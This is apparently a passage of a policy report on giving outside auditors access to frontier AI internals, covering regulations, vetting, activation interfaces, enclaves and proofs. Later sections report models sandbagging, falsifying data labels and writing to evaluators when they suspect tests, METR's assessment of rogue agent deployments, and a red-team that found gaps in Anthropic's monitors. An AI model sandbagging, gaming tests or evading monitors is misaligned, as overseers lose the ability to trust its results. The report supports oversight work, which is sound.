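AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is less elaborate. It sets minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and a list of known vulnerabilities, and that they be able to fine-tune the model if its users can.

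Under a rule that requires sufficient access, the access depends on the question being investigated. A chemist checking a model's answers doesn't need activations, but Larkfield can hardly work without them. Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1, like the EU's code, doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. If a developer said fine-tuning was sufficient and Larkfield disagreed, the standard wouldn't clearly settle the dispute.

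Apollo Research and AVERI's parity rule avoids much of this argument because it depends on what the developer's own staff have already done. If they used probes, Larkfield would normally get activations too. The access only has to be "functionally equivalent", so the developer may provide it through a different, more secure interface.

Two further proposals would strengthen the rule. The first is that evaluators should get activations by default when there is reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely writes about being tested. This partly makes up for developers who never look at activations themselves. The second is that if a company steers its model away from recognising tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Otherwise only the company would know how its model behaves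 when it doesn't suspect a test.

Parity would give evaluators different access at different companies, depending on how each company tests its own models. This would make their results harder to compare, a drawback that parity's supporters don't discuss. A fixed list such as AL2 or AL3 would make comparison easier, but parity is better for checking a company's claims about its own tests.

### Vetting people by the danger of the tool

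Biologists have dealt for longer with the question of whom to trust. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose rules for programs trained on biological data, such as those that predict how a change in a virus would affect its spread. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and asks more of users as the risk rises:

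| Risk | Example of a tool | To get the full model | To use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
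| 4, high | Model of dangerous pathogens, validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

From level 2 upwards, the requirement is one step lower for access through an interface. The developer keeps the weights and can monitor use and block suspicious requests. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model. Anyone can use a version through an interface, but only academics and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

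Carter and Butchello also describe how developers could check users who want access. An institutional email address may be enough to show that a user is legitimate. Before accepting a user's reason for wanting access, a developer might hold a video call, look at an identity document and check for publications or a relevant employer. For a specific project, it would look at grant documents or speak to a colleague. The framework is based on case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop, but not on a trial of whether such checks stop malicious users.

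Carter and Butchello's framework concerns people who want to use a tool, and auditors differ from them in some ways. It asks developers to treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, which would cover many auditors. But it also requires a specific project, which suits someone checking a claim much better than someone looking for unknown dangers. Anthropic's researchers, for example, couldn't have written a project plan for the Russian answers before they noticed them. The framework also has only two depths of access, so it can't distinguish an evaluator who reads activations from one who changes them.

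Still, a check like NTI's determines whether a particular evaluator should have access, which Charnock and colleagues leave out. Their levels cover only how much access an evaluator needs. A developer needs to make both decisions, and should make them separately so that it can't reject an awkward request for activations by calling the person who made it unqualified.

### What the EU's code requires

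The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply, but developers may use other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign the code that month.

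Under Appendix 3.4 of the code's safety chapter, evaluation teams should receive adequate model access, including activations, gradients, logits and the chain of thought, "as appropriate". Teams should also get the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results where these suit the risk and the method. The code treats at least 20 business days for evaluation as appropriate for most risks and methods. This norm allows exceptions, although Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe it as a requirement. They found no leading company that had given outside evaluators more time.

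It is unclear whether outside evaluators can rely on the list of internals in Appendix 3.4. Apollo Research describes the list as a standard for in-house evaluators, and argues for parity partly to extend it to outside ones. But Charnock and colleagues apply it to both. If Apollo Research is right, the clause that names activations helps only people who can already see them.

Much also depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They present AL1 as the minimum a signatory must provide, but add that best practice isn't always enough to comply.

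Charnock and colleagues' match of AL1 to best practice is convincing, because the code defines best practice as what developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risk. Their match of AL2 to the state of the art is weaker. The code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", and researchers have long used white-box methods on open-weight models. By that definition, at least some of AL3 was already state of the art in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues put white-box access beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator was known to have used it on a closed model. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to settle what counts as state-of-the-art access.

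Even then, an evaluator would have to show that the access was necessary. Larkfield could point out that the code's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms, and that under the code, developers should minimise the risk of this. The developer could reply that fine-tuning reveals hidden ability better than probes do, and the experiments would support that claim. Larkfield's case would be stronger if it wanted to know whether the model recognises tests at all, since fine-tuning reveals little about that. The text of the code therefore won't settle most disputes about internals, and evidence about which tools work will matter more.

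Appendix 3.5 of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. To count as independent, a person or organisation must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A single academic can therefore qualify. However, the developer appoints the evaluators, and it can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

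Both exemptions have weak points. Under the first, a developer shows that two models are similarly safe partly by comparing their benchmark results, which are less informative about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer may also use a model released before July 2025 as the safe reference if it knows enough about that model and meets the code's other conditions. Under the second, a developer that sets stricter requirements for qualifications and security will find fewer evaluators and can more easily claim that there are none. Accreditation would help, because a public list of qualified evaluators would make that claim harder to defend.

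### When the regulator wants to look

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the right to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether a company complies when the documents it has supplied aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, as long as they are independent of AI developers.

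Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose AI model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but this wording is broad enough to cover them. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

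This is the strongest right of access in any of these rules, and it applies whether or not a company has signed the code. The Commission gained it only recently, on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a year after developers' duties began. It is meant for cases where something already looks wrong, so it can't replace routine evaluation before each release. An evaluator such as Larkfield can't invoke Article 92 itself, and could work under it only if the Commission decided to investigate and then appointed the evaluator.

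### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. But a developer can refuse all outside evaluators as long as it describes its approach truthfully. It also decides who qualifies as one, and the law doesn't mention access to activations or weights.

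Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but gives outside evaluators no right to examine a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that laws of this kind generally require a company to have safety policies but set few standards for what the policies must achieve. Under such laws, an auditor can check whether the company follows its own policies, but has little basis for saying that they are too weak.

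California's publication duties don't make audits easier to get, but they still help evaluators by making it riskier for companies to exaggerate an audit. If a company writes that outsiders tested its model, readers can ask what access the testers had, and a false answer may break the law.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit, whereas California and New York let companies avoid audits altogether. How much access to internals this gives auditors depends on what they have to establish. They can check whether a company followed its own procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff, but they need access to the model itself to check a claim that it doesn't hide its abilities.

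Brundage and colleagues recommend annual or twice-yearly reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, but a new review whenever a company trains or releases a major model. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, an annual audit alone would leave most releases unexamined for months.

### The White House accord

The main federal agreement is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to put controls in place, work with an independent external auditor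 to assess whether they are effective, and have a committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law.

The companies have since agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might check. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete their work.

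These deadlines don't specify how much access an auditor gets. A company could meet them by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies, or by hiring Larkfield and giving it access to model activations. The company chooses the auditor and can refuse any request without breaking a law. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the officials overseeing the accord, known as the Super Intelligence Force, have no statutory authority. The accord may still matter because journalists can easily check whether the six companies met their public deadline for hiring an auditor, though they will find it much harder to learn what the auditor was allowed to see.

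### Federal testing and pending bills

The government also tests models itself, including with the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 (June 2026). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but a month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't tell who would do the testing or whether the testers would see model internals.

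*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration has also been directly involved in deciding which companies may use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives officials power over customers' access, but it doesn't give evaluators any right to examine the models. A company could win approval to use a model without learning how it works.

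Congress is considering stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act is the proposal most relevant to model internals, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, Apollo Research and Larkfield, these evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill. The Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a regulator could insist on access even without inspectors on site. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

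The government could also make audits a condition of buying AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies require an audit at a stated assurance level before buying AI for sensitive work such as health care and defence. Apollo Research similarly points to provisions on AI evaluation in the 2026 defence act. A company could refuse the audit, but it would lose the contract. This approach needs less new law than a general audit requirement, but it wouldn't cover developers who don't sell to the government, or models that a company keeps for itself.

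### Who these rules leave out

Few of these proposals and rules deliberately exclude small firms, but large firms can meet many of the conditions more easily. An evaluator with one big client is more likely to fail the EU code's test of financial independence than an evaluator with fifty clients. At AAL-2, auditors would need varied sources of income, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. A firm of six might have only one other client and nobody to replace a colleague who had to step aside.

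Legal risk is another obstacle. A company whose share price falls after a critical report might sue the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may sensibly decline to examine the riskiest systems. It proposes a safe harbor for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. Small audit firms would benefit most, since large accounting firms can already afford lawyers.

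Academics can count as independent under the EU code, work as technical analysts in an audit without accreditation, and use their publications to pass most of NTI's checks. But none of these schemes requires a company to reply to academics who contact it. The EU code comes closest, because it separately requires companies to let outside evaluators study models after release. According to Charnock and colleagues, this covers the chain of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards, which is roughly black-box access. Academics still need the company's invitation to study a closed model's activations.

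People outside established institutions have the hardest time getting access. A retired virologist who works alone, for example, might know more about a dangerous experiment than anyone at Larkfield but have no institutional email address. Carter and Butchello found that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decision.

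Foreign evaluators face barriers regardless of their expertise. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and auditors at AAL-4 might need security clearances. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to endorse the same auditing standards and share in appointing the board that oversees auditors, which would make it easier for one country to accept another's auditors. Until a similar arrangement exists, a Kenyan or Brazilian evaluator can look inside an American model only if the company agrees, even though people in both countries use the same models.

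## Technical ways to open internals to outsiders without releasing the model

A company can use four main designs to show outsiders its model's activations without handing over the weights: activation interfaces, remote execution, secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs. Outside researchers have used the first two on open-weight models. Testers have examined one closed model in secure enclaves, but they looked only at its answers. Cryptographic proofs remain too slow for most audits.

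| Design | What the outsider sends | Where the work runs | What comes back | Largest language model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation interface | Prompts and a choice of layers to read or change | The host's servers | Activations, or scores computed from them | 123 billion weights |
| Remote execution | A short program | The host's servers, during the model's own calculation | Any values the program saves | 405 billion weights |
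| Secure enclave | Encrypted prompts and code that both sides approve | A sealed machine that neither side can read | The results both sides agreed to release | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size unpublished) |
| Cryptographic proof | A question about the model | The developer's servers | An answer, with proof that a particular model produced it | 13 billion weights |

### Interfaces to chosen activations

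The simplest design adds a few options to the service that customers already use. The outsider sends a prompt and names a layer, and the service either returns that layer's activations or changes them before the model continues. Goodfire launched a commercial service of this kind, Ember, for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

Speed used to be a serious obstacle. Companies serve models quickly by recording the chip's sequence of steps once and replaying it for every token, but older research tools interrupt that sequence to run the researcher's code. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured the delay when steering one layer of an 8-billion-weight model. The time between tokens rose by 154 percent with NNsight and 443 percent with TransformerLens, both popular tools. Their own system, which builds the researcher's operation into the recorded sequence, added 1.2 percent.

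OrigaMI reduced output by less than 2 percent on average across nine operations and four models. Sparse autoencoders reduce it more because their dictionaries take up so much memory. Running them on five layers cut output by up to 30 percent, though an operator can switch them off when nobody needs them. Blum and colleagues note that Google already uses probes to detect misuse of the Gemini models it serves to users. A company can therefore hardly argue that simple probes take too much compute to run for an auditor.

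Security is a better argument for restricting access to activations, because they can reveal the weights. Much of a model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Suppose a tiny matrix turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*x* + 5*y*, 3*x* + *y*). An outsider who can set the input and read the output can send (1, 0) to get (2, 3), then send (0, 1) to get (5, 1), and now has all four weights. If the input lists have 8,192 numbers, 8,192 inputs are enough to copy the matrix. An outsider who can only read the matrix's inputs and outputs can still solve for the weights after enough ordinary prompts.

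A company can make this much harder by returning activations only between whole layers, so that many computation steps separate one reading from the next, and by limiting how many activations anyone can collect. It could also run the auditor's probe itself and return only the score, which is a few bytes. But then the company learns what the auditor is looking for and could train its next model to avoid detection.

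OrigaMI isn't ready for outsiders who distrust each other, because it doesn't strictly separate the memory of different users' programs. An auditor would also need to know exactly which version of the model produced each activation. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) recommends that interfaces report that version and state which internals they don't offer.

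### One probe from start to finish

Remote execution gives researchers more freedom, because they send a program instead of choosing from a fixed set of options. The main service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which a team at Northeastern University runs with money from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write their programs with its NNsight library.

Larkfield, the invented six-person firm from the previous section, could use NDIF to practise on Llama 3.1 70B before it asks a developer for access to a closed model. To build a probe that detects sandbagging, it writes 1,000 prompts, half asking the model to do its best on a test and half asking it to underperform. It then registers for a free key and installs NNsight, which downloads an outline of the model's parts and their sizes, without the weights.

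Larkfield's program saves the activations at layer 40 for the last token of each prompt. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the library turns the program into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF, where the model is already running, split across several chips. NDIF feeds the prompts to the model, carries out Larkfield's operations at the right points in the model's computation, and stores the activations for Larkfield to download.

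Larkfield gets back 1,000 lists of 8,192 numbers each, which take up about 16 megabytes at two bytes per number. It uses a laptop to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on 800 of the lists and test it on the other 200. If the probe works, Larkfield can send a second program that pushes the activations towards "do your best" and see whether the model's test score rises. *Remote Execution*, the guide to a small add-on library called lmprobe, shows how to do the training in a few commands, although the library's developers warn that they haven't fully tested the remote part.

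The request is small because Larkfield chose one layer and one token. If it had saved all 80 layers for every token of 1,000 prompts, each 500 tokens long, it would have had to download about 655 gigabytes. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of a European copy of NDIF sometimes waited up to 30 minutes for their activations. Doing the calculation on the server and returning only the result is usually better, and also leaks less information.

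NDIF is free and saves researchers from loading the model themselves. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it ran experiments faster than a dedicated machine for models of 3 billion weights or more. The largest language model it offers is Llama 3.1 405B. It hosts no closed models, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt the same design while keeping their weights secret.

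A company that did so would have to change the outline that NNsight downloads, because it reveals the model's width and number of layers, which companies treat as secrets. The company would also have to check what each program returns, since a program that can save any value could copy weights with the trick described above. Finally, it would have to keep researchers' code from reaching anything else on its servers. The 2024 design accepted only a list of known operations, but NDIF's *nnsight* guide now describes running the researcher's own code in a separate thread.

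A leading developer could do all of this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention that Anthropic built a remote inspection system called Garçon, which lets its own researchers run any code on large models. Each researcher needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive but keeps users from interfering with each other. Under Apollo Research's parity rule, an outside evaluator could ask for something equivalent.

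### Secure enclaves

An auditor using an interface or a remote service has to show its prompts and probes to whoever runs the model. A secure enclave can hide the prompts and probes from the developer and the weights from the auditor.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of all the software it is running. Each side sends its secrets only after checking that the fingerprint matches the software it approved. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

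OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the PySyft software for this purpose, tried this approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot tested GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds of computing time. The pilot protected no real secrets, and the evaluators could see the model's whole architecture.

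In 2026 Google DeepMind allowed the first tests of a closed model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a local context. The weights went into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip at Google Cloud, and AVERI decrypted and judged the answers itself.

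This is real progress, because both sides brought secrets they cared about. However, the protection was weaker than the announcement implied. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind was unable to see the prompts and responses. That depends on what the code inside the enclave does. Under the plan, Google could hide parts of its code as long as those parts used only approved functions that can't send data out. But the model depended on some of Google's private functions, and replacing them was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code.

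Google also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Enclaves are supposed to be safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the other party to the test. AVERI was still better protected than if it had sent its prompts through Google's ordinary interface, but it had to trust Google for part of the guarantee. A neutral cloud provider and fully inspectable code would remove most of the need for that trust.

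Neither pilot read any activations, but the design allows it. The approved code could include Larkfield's probe without the developer learning what it detects or Larkfield seeing the weights. But the enclave protects only its inputs, so if the approved code returned the activations entering and leaving a weight matrix, Larkfield could still work out the weights. Tlaie and Farrell therefore treat the privacy of inputs and of outputs as separate problems.

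Fine-tuning a model inside an enclave is harder than reading its activations there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says enclaves could in principle cover a model's whole lifecycle, but are easier to use for running a finished model. This is a drawback for auditors because fine-tuning revealed more than probing activations did in the sandbagging experiments.

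The computing overhead is small. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 percent, although that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not the Gemini pilot. They say legal agreements and code review take more effort. Development is expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years. The largest models need many chips working together, and nobody has yet shown an enclave of that size running this kind of test. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model.

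### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. It relies on mathematics instead of special hardware, so an auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company.

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its weights, which reveals nothing about them but would change if any weight changed. Larkfield then sends a prompt and its probe. The developer runs the model on the prompt, applies the probe, and returns the score with a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it. Larkfield can check the proof in much less time than the developer needed to make it. A developer that used a better-behaved model or invented the score would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

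In this version, the developer sees the prompt and the probe, and Larkfield learns only the score. Larkfield usually also has to know the model's architecture, because the proof follows the model's calculation step by step. The proof can't show that customers get the model with that fingerprint. To show that, the developer would have to attach proofs to the answers it gives customers or let someone inspect its servers.

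The main obstacle is the computing time these proofs take. zkLLM, a system Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a test with 10,000 prompts would take one machine more than three months, and leading models are far larger. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. For now, proofs are most useful for a few important claims, such as that the model an auditor tested is the one a regulator approved.

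### Tools for open-weight models

Developers have also released tools that make open-weight models easier to study. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Training sparse autoencoders often takes more computing than any other part of a study that uses them, so the release saves other researchers a lot of computing. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

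Neuronpedia is a public website where people can explore such dictionaries without writing code. A visitor can type a sentence, see which entries respond to it, and steer some of the models by turning an entry up or down. In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracing tools, which diagram how a model's internal features led from the prompt to the next word. Users can make these diagrams on Neuronpedia. The first versions worked on models of 1 to 2 billion weights, far smaller than Anthropic's own.

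A small firm with good engineers can now study the internals of very large open-weight models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion weights. To do this, its staff had to modify the software that serves the model. Goodfire has since agreed to assess OpenAI's closed models, so skills learned on open models can help a firm gain access to closed ones.

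University groups can use NDIF for large models and their own computers for small ones. A model with 2 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. *CircuitKIT* (2026) lets a student use one command to search for the parts of a small model responsible for a behaviour.

The clearest case of domain experts using these methods comes from biology. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute worked with Goodfire on Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. To check what the dictionary entries meant, they had to compare them with what biologists already knew about genomes. One entry responded to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacteria, and others marked the boundaries between parts of genes.

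This was a scientific study, not an audit, and an interpretability firm helped the biologists. It is better evidence for pairing domain experts with interpretability specialists than for the idea that a virologist can audit a model alone. *NDIF*, a 2026 presentation to neuroscientists, compares changing a model's activations to lesion studies in brains. That comparison may attract people with useful skills, but the presentation doesn't describe anyone from outside the field finding a fault this way.

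### Whether the tools widen participation

Free tools have clearly helped people who already do this kind of research, but the evidence that they bring in new people is weak. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises more than 100 universities and labs but doesn't show how many could not otherwise have done such work.

For the European pilot, Heithoff and colleagues received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers, partly for their expertise in interpretability. Selecting for expertise was sensible when testing a new system, but it excluded most of the people wider access is meant to reach. Participants could use a model with 70 billion weights for free, but they mostly chose GPT-2 and a model with 8 billion weights. Large models are still slower and harder to work with.

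All the experts who answered the pilot's survey gave the highest rating to the idea that no-code tools would help non-technical people. This was a prediction, and few experts answered; the percentages that Heithoff and colleagues report are consistent with six respondents. Some participants also worried that such tools would hide complications users need to understand.

Hardware costs remain a barrier for anyone who wants to work without a shared service. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of chip memory, or more than a dozen of the 80-gigabyte chips that many laboratories use. They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25 percent. More capable open-weight models were available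 for much of that time, so publishing weights was not enough to get most researchers to study them. The survey is too old to show whether NDIF has changed this.

Access can also depend on location. lmprobe's guide says NDIF accepts only users in the United States, but NDIF's *Get Started* page describes its models as "open for public use". Groups elsewhere would have to check whether they are eligible before planning a project around NDIF.

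The skill barrier is changing faster. NDIF now publishes instructions for AI coding agents, so a biologist could describe an experiment in ordinary language and have an agent write the program. But the biologist would still have to notice if a probe meant to detect dangerous knowledge had only learned to recognise long words. That takes experience with controls and false alarms, which an agent might not supply. Better tools also can't help much if the interpretability methods themselves add little. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* cites a test called CHIVE, in which interpretability techniques did not help AI agents predict how a model would behave in changed circumstances.

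### From open models to closed ones

Most of what outsiders learn with these tools is about models they can download, while the most capable models are closed. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) call this the surrogate problem and study it with eleven models from four families. They compare the models' predictions, the parts of the input that affect those predictions, and the models' internal mechanisms. Researchers can make the first two comparisons with a closed model if its interface returns log-probabilities. For example, they can remove one word at a time and see how the odds of each answer change. They can't compare internal mechanisms this way, and two models may give the same answers for different reasons.

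Methods transfer from open models to closed ones better than findings do. If Larkfield's procedure works on several families of open models, it has a reasonable chance of working on a closed one. But its Llama probe won't work there, because each model arranges its activations differently, and the activation vectors may not even be the same length. Larkfield would have to collect new activations from the closed model, which only the developer can provide.

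Findings about training are even harder to transfer, because a fault in Gemma may come from Google's data or from a training step that another company doesn't use. Auditors can use an open model to learn that a kind of fault is possible and to practice finding it, but not to determine whether a particular closed model has it.

Open tools therefore widen participation mainly in research and training, and only indirectly in auditing closed models. A company could change that by running a service like NDIF for its own models, even if it started with an older one. Bucknall and Trager proposed this kind of research interface in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). The engineering has improved a great deal since then, so the main thing missing now is a company willing to offer such an interface.

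## What happened when outside evaluators were let in

AI companies brought outsiders into their offices before offering them any interface to a closed model's activations. Since March 2026, evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have attacked monitoring systems, examined records of a hack by AI agents and reviewed the companies' own tests. Most of this work has been about how the companies run their models, and only one of the announced projects, by Goodfire at OpenAI, is mainly about model internals.

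### Testing from a distance

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model by sending it prompts over the internet shortly before its release. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. Even so, Apollo Research found evidence that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and was very aware of being tested.

A short test is much less informative when the model behaves well. In 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also wrote about being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

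The suspicions that Astra wrote down can't explain the whole improvement. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 49 percent of those runs contained no written suspicion. Even if every falsified label came from that group, the falsification rate within it would be only about 0.35 percent. If Astra was behaving well only because it thought it was being tested, it would have to have recognised many more tests than it mentioned in writing. Evaluators would need access to activations to look for this unwritten recognition.

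Reading a model's raw reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. When Apollo asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". If a model is writing its reasoning for evaluators to read, they can't treat that text as private reasoning.

Remote evaluators also had little control over what they published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One contract excerpt defines confidential information to include anything an unreleased model writes, so an assessor would have needed OpenAI's written permission to publish those outputs, including any in which the model lied.

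Outsiders did improve some of OpenAI's work under these terms. Biology experts tried their own scenarios on a model that would answer any request, then scored how much it could help people with different levels of experience. METR and other assessors reviewed OpenAI's plan for fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to run this white-box test themselves, but their comments changed how OpenAI ran it. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations, which let readers judge the disagreement.

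### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was the first attempt to apply the same outside assessment to several leading companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about those models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.

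METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether the agents had the means to cause harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to stop, though it expected that limit to change within months.

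An evaluator can study means and opportunity by giving a model tasks and examining the company's defences. Motive is harder to establish, because a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being watched. Activations might have added the most here. In its summary of what the companies provided, METR mentions models, written reasoning and internal information, but not activations.

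The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. They could still remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project without any announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

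METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong. But the account shows that a company can influence a report without a veto, because the evaluator hopes to work with the company again.

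### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first assessment inside a leading AI company took place while METR was preparing that report. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise.

These systems exist only inside Anthropic, so nobody could have tested them by prompting a released model. The evaluator needed outside-the-box access, meaning a working view of the company's defences, but did not need the model's activations. METR also used the findings in its report on the four companies.

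One person can't examine a whole company in three weeks, and the exercise covered only a subset of Anthropic's monitoring. It could reveal holes in particular defences but not establish that the rest were sound.

### Six days at OpenAI

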